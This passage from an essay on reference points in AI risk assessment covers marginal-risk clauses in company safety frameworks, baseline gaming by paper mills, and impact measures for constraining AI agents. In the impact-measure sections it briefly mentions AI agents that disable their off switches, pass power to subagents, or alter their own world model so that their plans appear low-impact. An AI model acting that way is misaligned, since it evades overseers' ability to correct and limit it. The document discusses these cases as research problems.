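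In a randomised trial, the control group serves as the baseline. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that could also be used to make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure the manual skill the work requires. The trial divided 153 novices into a group with language models and a group with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

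If the groups were about the same size, these percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other. The trial therefore found no sign that the models of mid-2025 made success more likely, but with so few successes it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It also doesn't show what the stronger models of late 2026 would add.

The result would mean something different if the control group had used last year's models. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 20% with last year's models and 21% with this year's. The measured gain would be 15 percentage points over the internet alone and 1 point over last year's models. Both figures would be correct, but the second would measure only what the latest release adds. Anyone who took it as a measure of AI's total effect on biological risk would miss nearly all of that effect.

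### Who sets the reference point in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses baselines from specific years to define dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them. For AI research, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Rivals' new releases can't shift these baselines because they are set in the past.

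OpenAI requires safeguards once a model reaches such a level, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends whether they are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and the evidence about how well those developers protect them.

Under a separate clause, if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival did. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

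If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 40, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival would let OpenAI drop to 41. Whether it may go that far depends on the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI's leadership makes, overseen by a committee of its board. If the rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, OpenAI could argue that the extra risk is small.

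OpenAI may change these terms. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment.

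Anthropic moved further towards judging its own risk alongside that of its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the earlier commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

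The current policy still requires Anthropic to discuss *absolute risk*, the risk that remains after its safeguards, in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its models add little to the risk that others already pose. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. In that case it must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it as well.

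Competitors' conduct can make Anthropic's commitments stricter as well as looser. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that passes its threshold for automated AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay development if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

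Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers that sign it use another model as a reference point. If a developer classifies a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model for a particular risk, it can skip some of the usual work, such as independent external evaluation. The reference model must either predate the code or have gone through a full risk assessment under it. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

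These conditions make it hard to use a rival's careless release as an excuse, because a developer rarely knows how a rival built its model. But the conditions allow a new model to score negligibly higher than the reference on tests of dangerous capabilities. These differences could add up if each model that passed by comparison became the reference for the next. Requiring a full assessment of every reference model prevents this only if an assessment shortened by comparison with another model doesn't count as full.

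### Comparing the pace of research with the past

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on two baselines. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes dramatically faster for reasons that probably include automation. The second condition requires progress at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it observed before it had such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.

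Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, would now rise by only 5 without AI tools, and in fact rise by 11. Progress is then more than twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but only 10% faster than in the past. Anthropic settled in its July 2026 revision that the comparison is with the past, so the condition isn't met. It reasoned that if AI is merely making up for a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue at the same pace instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to detect the onset of dramatic self-improvement.

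The reasoning fits that purpose, and it also shows that a developer can change a reference point by clarifying it. This was the second revision that year to change how Anthropic applied the threshold. Anthropic publishes every change, but it also decides on the changes itself, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust.

The change didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. According to a document published the day before, its newest released model had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the document was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

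METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined the same question with access to Anthropic's private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

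The interval includes 2, so this figure alone can't show whether the rate had doubled. The figure also depends heavily on the baseline date. If the company kept up the new pace for several years, comparing each year with the one before would give 1.9 the first time and 1.0 every time after, as if AI were no longer speeding anything up. Comparing each year with the period before October 2025 would keep giving 1.9.

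### The case for a moving baseline

For a single decision, a baseline that includes other developers' models is often the right one. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding a second one prevents little, because people who want to misuse AI can use the first. Withholding it also gives up whatever good it would have done. Against a baseline fixed in 2021, both models look equally dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show how little withholding the second would reduce the risk.

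Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Both arguments treat the conduct of others as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own contribution is relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. "Unavoidably" is accurate for a model that people have already downloaded, but less accurate for one that a rival is still planning, since the rival may speed up or wait in response to what Anthropic does.

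Availability is also a matter of degree. The earlier model may be harder to use, its developer may later add safeguards or withdraw it, and a second model gives a malicious user an alternative. A comparison that counts a capability as "already available" once any model has it would leave out these factors.

### How small steps add up

The main objection is that each developer's release raises the next developer's baseline. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 3 points of risk to what already exists, and five developers each release a model that adds 2.

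| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Every release passes, but the total reaches 10 points, more than three times the limit, without anyone breaking the rule or misreporting anything. If the baseline were fixed at the beginning, the second release would fail because it would bring the total to 4 points.

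The example assumes that each model adds to the risk from earlier ones. If the later models only duplicate the first, the total stays at 2, and it is correct to approve them on a marginal comparison. The problem arises when each model is somewhat more capable than those already available, which is usually why a developer releases it.

OpenAI's framework counts only other developers' deployments in its baseline risk, so the company can't directly cite its own last release to excuse the next one. But a rival can cite OpenAI's release, and OpenAI can then cite the rival's. The baseline shifts much as it does with stepwise inaction, except that several companies move it.

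Measuring marginal risk can also miss the risk added by simultaneous releases. Suppose two developers release equivalent models on the same day, and either model alone would add 5 points of risk. If the first developer had held back, the second model would still have added the 5 points, so the first model's marginal risk is zero. The same is true of the second. Together the models add 5 points of risk, but none of it is attributed to either. If they had been released a week apart, all 5 points would have been attributed to the earlier model.

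### Paper mills that raised their own baseline

So far every developer has reported its reference point honestly. Electricity markets show what can happen when a company profits from inflating its reference point. In *demand response*, a grid operator pays large customers to use less power from the grid at certain times. Nobody can observe how much a factory would have used otherwise, so the operator estimates it from past consumption and pays for the difference between that estimate and actual use.

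The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated two paper mills in Maine that took part in such a programme in New England in 2007. Both had generators that normally supplied much of their electricity. The programme set a customer's initial baseline from its consumption over a few business days. The Commission found that the mills reduced their generators' output during that period and bought more grid power, which raised their baselines. They then resumed normal operation and collected payments for the apparent reduction.

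Suppose a mill needs 20 megawatts, generates 15 itself and buys 5. If it cuts its own generation to 5 megawatts while the operator is measuring, it has to buy 15, which becomes its baseline. When it turns the generator back up, its purchases fall to 5 again. The operator then pays the mill for a reduction of 10 megawatts, although the mill is doing what it did before it joined the programme.

The operator updated baselines, but it left out days on which it had accepted a customer's offer to reduce consumption. The mills offered reductions at the lowest permitted price, so the operator accepted their offers almost every day and their baselines stayed inflated.

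Rumford Paper Company settled in March 2013 without admitting or denying a violation. It agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty and return about $2.8 million. In August 2013 the Commission ordered the other mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to pay a $5 million penalty and return about $379,000. Lincoln disputed the findings.

No AI developer discussed here has been accused of anything similar. Inflating the risk posed by rivals would also be harder for a developer than turning down a generator is for a mill. But a developer could overstate how dangerous a rival's model is, or compare its own model with an older one that it had released with few safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's release rigorously gives some protection against such overstatement. The mills' baselines came from real meter readings, so checking the data's accuracy would not have exposed the problem, and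 the Commission had to ask why consumption had been high on those days.

### Fixed dates, outside judges and cumulative limits

The simplest protection is to tie the baseline to a fixed date, so that later releases can't raise it. Both companies already do this in places. OpenAI makes comparisons with 2021 and 2024. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

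A baseline fixed to a past date becomes hard to test against, because researchers in 2028 cannot give a control group the internet of 2021. Even a group that uses only the internet will find pages written by language models and search engines that answer with them, so repeated trials of the same design will gradually come to compare AI with AI. Researchers could preserve old models and copies of web pages, or compare new results with those of earlier trials, but the participants and laboratories would differ. A fixed date also determines only whether a model counts as dangerous, so protection can still weaken if the required safeguards depend on what rivals do.

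Another remedy is to let outsiders choose or check the baseline. METR's review shows that outsiders can reach a different conclusion from the company's. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a model passes the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic selects them, with the Trust's approval, and makes the final decision on the risk. The policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate.

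OpenAI's leaders have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want the limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Human ability is harder to manipulate as a reference point than a rival's latest model, because no single company controls it. But if the measure of human ability included what people can do with AI's help, each generation of models would raise the limit for the next.

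The proposal also depends on a shared measurement. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from internal code. The company doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

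With a cumulative limit, a developer could replace the reference policy as often as it liked during training, but would also keep the original and cap the total divergence from it. A cap of 1 nat would hold the folder assistant at a 69% chance of deleting without asking, however many stages followed. But training could then stall, which is the problem that replacing the reference was meant to solve. In a milder version, the developer would record the total divergence and have to run new safety tests whenever it passed a set amount.

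For releases, the equivalent is a cap on the total risk that all models add after a fixed date. With a cap of 3 points, the first developer in the example would use 2 and leave 1 for everyone else, so someone would have to decide how to share the allowance. That requires an authority over every developer. It also requires a way to quantify catastrophic risk, and nobody has one yet. If a model turns out to be riskier than estimated, the authority can't take it back once the developer has published it for anyone to download.

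A cumulative cap would give developers a reason to offset the risks they add, for example by paying for better defences against cyberattacks. This would usually be welcome, unlike putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. But if developers earned credit for reducing risk, someone would have to estimate how high the risk would have been without their help, and developers would profit from an overestimate, as the paper mills did.

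## Whether a baseline can avoid value judgments and still constrain a capable agent

A company that picks a control group or a reference model has to decide what counts as normal. Impact measures were meant to minimize such decisions, so that a designer could limit an AI system without first writing down what people value.

### The hope of a limit without values

*Low impact agency* gives several reasons to think that impact is easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether an event was good often agree that it was big. In its example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact but disagree about whether anyone should do it. Where people disagree about impact too, a designer can treat an act as high-impact if anyone thinks it is. Overestimating impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. The measure can also track things that nobody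 cares about for their own sake, such as the Moon, whose disappearance would count as a large impact because of its effects on things people do care about.

AUP relies on a similar idea. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains it, an action that strongly affects many auxiliary goals probably affects the true goal too, so the designer doesn't need to know the true goal. The SafeLife results give this some support, because AUP reduced side effects there using an auxiliary goal that contained no information about what anyone wanted.

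The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a problem that shows how ambitious it is to hope that a baseline can avoid value judgments and still constrain a capable agent. An AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. No existing technology can copy a strawberry that precisely, so the AI would have to be very powerful, and an impact measure would have to keep it from doing anything beyond the task.

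### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah doubts that any impact measure can avoid value judgments, constrain a capable agent, and still leave the agent useful. He wants a measure to be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values; safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe; and useful, meaning that the agent can still do worthwhile things. He argues that researchers working on impact measures clearly aim for objectivity and safety but usually say little about usefulness, and he expects a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the other two.

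The best argument for his view is that a measure with no values cannot treat a good change more leniently than a bad one of the same size. Suppose one system cures ten million people of a disease and another infects ten million healthy people with it. A measure that counts any change in people's health penalises both equally, so a limit strict enough to prevent the epidemic also prevents the cure. A rule that penalises only losses might separate the two, but such rules also let agents disable their off switches.

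Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where an AI system earns reward for production and loses points for each kilogram of waste it releases, whether the waste is poison or harmless oxygen. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points, but one releases 2 kilograms of poison and the other releases 6 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ points per kilogram, the poisonous reaction scores 10 − 2λ and the harmless one 10 − 6λ, so the poisonous reaction scores higher at every positive λ. Above λ = 5, both reactions score below zero and the system shuts the plant down.

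Defenders of impact measures can reply that a measure only needs to permit some useful tasks. The task reward already reflects the designer's values, and it can outweigh the penalty for changes the task requires. Someone who wants two strawberries doesn't need a system free to cure diseases, and could ask people to approve larger projects one at a time. The plant's designer could also repair the measure by adding the single fact that poison is worse than oxygen.

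That repair makes the measure somewhat less objective. Shah's objection is therefore weaker against a measure that needs only a few value judgments than against one that has none. Researchers disagree largely about how few are enough and whether any of them belong in the baseline.

### What happens by default or what should happen

Adam Shimi asked about the baseline in the comments on Vika Krakovna's post. The default outcome is sometimes good and sometimes bad, as when a car that does nothing hits a pedestrian, and he wondered why the measure didn't penalise an agent for changing a good default and encourage it to depart from a bad one.

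Krakovna answered that the baseline is meant only to filter out what happens by default, not to specify what should happen. Specifying that usually takes human input for each new environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

Shimi still felt a difference between killing someone by doing nothing and *not* killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna suspected that this was partly due to the wording, because "killing" already implies responsibility. She argued that if nobody deploys the agent and a person dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

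The red light example shows a fault in the stepwise baseline, which filters out a death that the agent helped to cause. The initial inaction baseline corrects this fault without any judgment about whether deaths are bad, so the example doesn't prove that baselines need value judgments.

A duty to act is harder to capture. Suppose a town puts a lifeguard robot on a beach that never had a lifeguard, and the robot watches a swimmer drown. The swimmer would also have drowned if the robot had stood idle or if the town had never bought it, so the robot gets no penalty under either kind of inaction baseline. The town would still say that the robot failed. Krakovna would leave rescues to the task reward. That works if the designer remembered to reward them, but an impact measure gives no protection if the designer forgot.

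A person could also supply the value judgments when they are needed. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Kosoy (2021) for agents that can hand any decision to a human. It compares such an agent's performance with that of an agent that hands over every decision. This reference point reflects the human's values without anyone having to write them down, but it is used to judge performance, not to penalize impact.

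### Harm compared with a default

Researchers who try to define harm have run into the same question. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Let U measure how well off the person is, and suppose that it depends only on the outcome. If the agent's action led to outcome y, then

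harm = Σ P(y* under the default, given what happened) · max(U(y*) − U(y), 0)

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. As in relative reachability, the "max" means that only losses count. The agent then maximises U − λ · harm, which has the same form as an impact penalty. The difference is that U contains the person's own preferences.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover on their own. But compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, and they make up 10% of all patients.

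A reward based only on survival does not distinguish between the treatments. A designer could subtract points for deaths after treatment 2, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such correction is reliable. If an objective depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, then under mild conditions some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make an agent with that objective cause needless harm, even if the agent trained again after the change. This is a strong argument for comparing outcomes with *some* default.

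The proof doesn't determine which default to use, and the choice can change whether an act counts as harmful. Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives the patient nothing and the patient dies. The natural default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of the patients who die without it, so the expected harm is 0.6. Now suppose the doctor is replaced by a passing stranger with no duty of care. The natural default is then no treatment, which is what the stranger gave, so the harm is zero. The two cases differ only in the duty of care. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about harm, just as a researcher has to choose the control group for a trial.

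Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome below the default level where some alternative would have led to a better one. Their notion of cause is more careful than "would not have happened otherwise", to handle cases where a second cause was waiting to do the same damage. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a European country where they don't, even though the waiter loses the same amount of money in both places.

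Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the default, because the definition then shows exactly what they disagree about. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened after a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system.

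They object to default actions because an agent that takes the default is never counted as doing harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor has harmed the patient, but the measured harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default. A stepwise penalty has the same property, since it is zero whenever the agent takes the no-op. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), adds that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats no patients is counted as doing no harm.

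Richens and colleagues would handle the allergic reaction by choosing no treatment as the default for that question. They also show that using a default level of well-being has its own problems. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals money from him, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with the $1 he started with, so if that is the default level, the theft did no harm. The theft would count as harm only if the default were more money than Bob ever had.

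Neither group offers a way to find the default without judging what people owe each other. Both give up what Shah calls objectivity, but they can be more useful as a result. Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no dose as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. But the designer had to specify that milder symptoms are better. Judging which outcomes are better is easy in medicine and much harder for a system that acts in the world at large.

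### Pedestrians, pigeons and lost options

Even with the right baseline, the designer of an impact measure has to decide how much each change counts. Armstrong compared a dead pedestrian with a pigeon flying away. Krakovna thought that penalizing lost options already ranks the two correctly, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options.

Koen Holtman, who had also worked on penalties for lost options, raised the harder case of a robot that has to drive over one human, several pigeons or several cats. People have very particular views about the value of these lives, and he doubted that a designer could reproduce those views by tuning constants in a penalty formula.

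A calculation supports both of them. Suppose a road has one pedestrian and four pigeons, each described only as alive or dead, and the measure is undiscounted relative reachability. Killing the pedestrian puts half of all states out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Killing one pigeon also gives 0.5, and killing two gives 0.75, so the agent would rather hit the pedestrian than two pigeons. Now suppose the description includes nine different things that a living pedestrian might be doing. The pedestrian's death then removes 90% of the states, for a deviation of 0.9. This is more than the deviation for killing three pigeons (0.875) but less than for killing four (about 0.94). As Krakovna said, a person's death can remove more options than a pigeon's. But the ranking depends on how finely the designer describes people and pigeons, and enough pigeons will always outweigh the person.

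An impact measure that counts physical changes can do even worse. *Low impact agency* repeats Armstrong's argument in which an AI realises that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The review concludes that an impact measure has to include some account of what matters to people.

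Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some such knowledge, though she wanted to use as little as possible. She thought agents could plausibly learn what they need without explicit human input, for example from how people have arranged the world. The measure could then give more weight to some states, such as those where the cats are alive.

Holtman thought that an impact measure could bring in human knowledge indirectly. For example, if the designer defines bad impact as whatever makes the owner press a "do not like" button, the signal is a single bit, but it depends on everything the owner knows and cares about. He added that a rule to keep the real world close to its present state also contains a huge amount of such knowledge. He seems to be right, and this makes "objectivity" ambiguous. A baseline can reflect human values that nobody wrote down, because people shaped the world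 it describes.

### Limiting power and limiting side effects

Turner suggested that people wanted impact measures to serve two different purposes, stopping a very capable AI from seizing power and preventing unwanted side effects, such as breaking vases or killing ten cats when the alternative was killing two pigeons. He focuses on power because he thinks preventing side effects is hopeless if a superhuman agent is free to seek power.

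Turner expects that any clean solution to the problem of power won't require building the meaning of things into the measure. There is good reason to expect this, because power helps with almost any goal. An agent that gains a lot of power becomes better at most of the auxiliary goals a designer might pick, including random ones, so the designer can detect the change without picking the right goals.

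Turner thinks that such measures can also prevent many side effects, but that preventing all of them would take knowledge of human values. Whether killing cats is worse than killing pigeons depends on what people care about. AUP also won't register effects that are too far away to change the agent's own options, such as breaking a vase on the other side of the planet.

Holtman agreed that limiting power should require less of this knowledge. But he thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when parties with different goals compete in the same world, so researchers would need models that compare the parties' power. Turner replied that the simplest workable design keeps the AI itself from gaining much power. Armstrong's work on subagents counts against that reply, because an agent can give power to another system without gaining any itself.

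If that loophole could be closed, Turner's approach would partly answer Shah. The measure would be objective and would prevent one large class of catastrophes, while leaving the system useful for tasks that need little power. It would do less for a system whose job requires a lot of power, such as running a national electricity grid.

### Better prediction in a chaotic world

Lindner and colleagues describe a problem that gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, even if it honestly tries to keep its impact low. In a chaotic world, even ordinary movement leads to a very different future from standing still. A weak predictor doesn't foresee most of the differences, but a strong one, such as an agent with a powerful physics engine, foresees many of them, and each one adds to the penalty.

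Suppose a measure tracks 1,000 facts and subtracts λ points for each fact that differs from an inaction baseline. A delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a safe route and 11 for a shortcut that starts a fire. The fire changes 40 of the facts. A weak model predicts that the safe route will change 3 facts, none of them among those 40. A strong model predicts that the safe route will change 900 facts, mostly through its effects on the weather. These include 36 of the 40, so the fire adds only 4 changed facts to the total.

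| | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Facts changed by the safe route | 3 | 900 |
| Facts changed by the shortcut | 43 | 904 |
| The safe route beats the shortcut if λ is | above 0.025 | above 0.25 |
| The safe route beats standing still if λ is | below about 3.3 | below about 0.011 |

With the weak predictor, the robot behaves correctly for any λ between 0.025 and 3.3. No λ works with the strong predictor, because the robot never moves if λ is above about 0.012, and takes the shortcut and starts the fire if λ is lower. Lindner and colleagues call the pull towards doing nothing an *inaction incentive*. It also affects the stepwise baseline if the measure looks ahead. Making the agent worse at prediction would remove the incentive, but they reject this because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

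One remedy, which goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to describe the world more coarsely. A system that forecasts demand for an online shop works better with broad totals than with a model of every customer. Similarly, an impact measure could track a region's average rainfall over a decade and ignore whether it rains next Tuesday.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons why using a coarser description of the world may fail. First, the world is just as chaotic under a coarser description, so some small disturbances will still change coarse facts, such as the weather over a whole region. Second, an advanced system may do better if it can change its own description of the world, and the designer then no longer controls how coarse that description is. *Low impact agency* adds a more worrying version of the second problem. Because the agent calculates impact from its own model of the world,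 it has a reason to alter the model until its plans appear to have little impact.

Another remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. Lindner and colleagues recommend averaging over every disturbance the agent didn't cause, and *Low impact agency* suggests counting only effects the agent can predict. This helps a weak predictor more than a strong one. In Armstrong and Levinstein's election example, an agent that knew the voter well enough would foresee that apricots for breakfast would get Alice elected, so the breakfast would count as a large impact.

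Lindner and colleagues attribute the difficulty to some side effects being worse than others. People don't usually mind if a robot changes the weather by moving around, but they would mind if it caused a hurricane. The researchers leave it to the deviation measure to distinguish the two, which requires some idea of which changes are bad. As prediction improves, designers therefore need value judgments more, because they can infer less from the size of a change about whether it matters.

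### What an experiment could settle

Researchers could easily test the argument about prediction by training agents in the same chaotic world with increasingly accurate predictors and recording the range of λ that gives safe and useful behaviour each time. Lindner and colleagues' argument implies that the range will shrink as the predictors improve. The same experiment could show whether coarse descriptions or probabilities stop the range from disappearing, and up to what level of predictive accuracy.

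Holtman's doubt about lost options is also testable. People could rank a set of accidents by how bad they are, and researchers could compare that ranking with the rankings that different measures produce. A survey could check whether people agree more about impact than about value. Turner's view of power needs a harder test, with agents that can acquire resources or build other systems, since agents in the grid worlds and SafeLife had little power to gain.

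Experiments can only partly settle Shah's objection. He considers a measure safe only if it prevents every catastrophe. Researchers could refute a claim that some measure is both safe and useful by finding one catastrophe it permits, but no finite set of tests could confirm that it permits none. Someone who only wants to make catastrophes less likely could be satisfied with much less evidence.

An experiment can't settle whether the stranger harmed the patient, because two people could agree on every fact about the disease, the treatment and what would have happened otherwise, and still choose different defaults. The same is true of Shimi's question. A designer who wants to know what a system changed should compare the actual world with one where nobody deployed it, but holding the system to a duty requires a comparison with a world where it did its duty, and somebody has to decide what that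 duty was.
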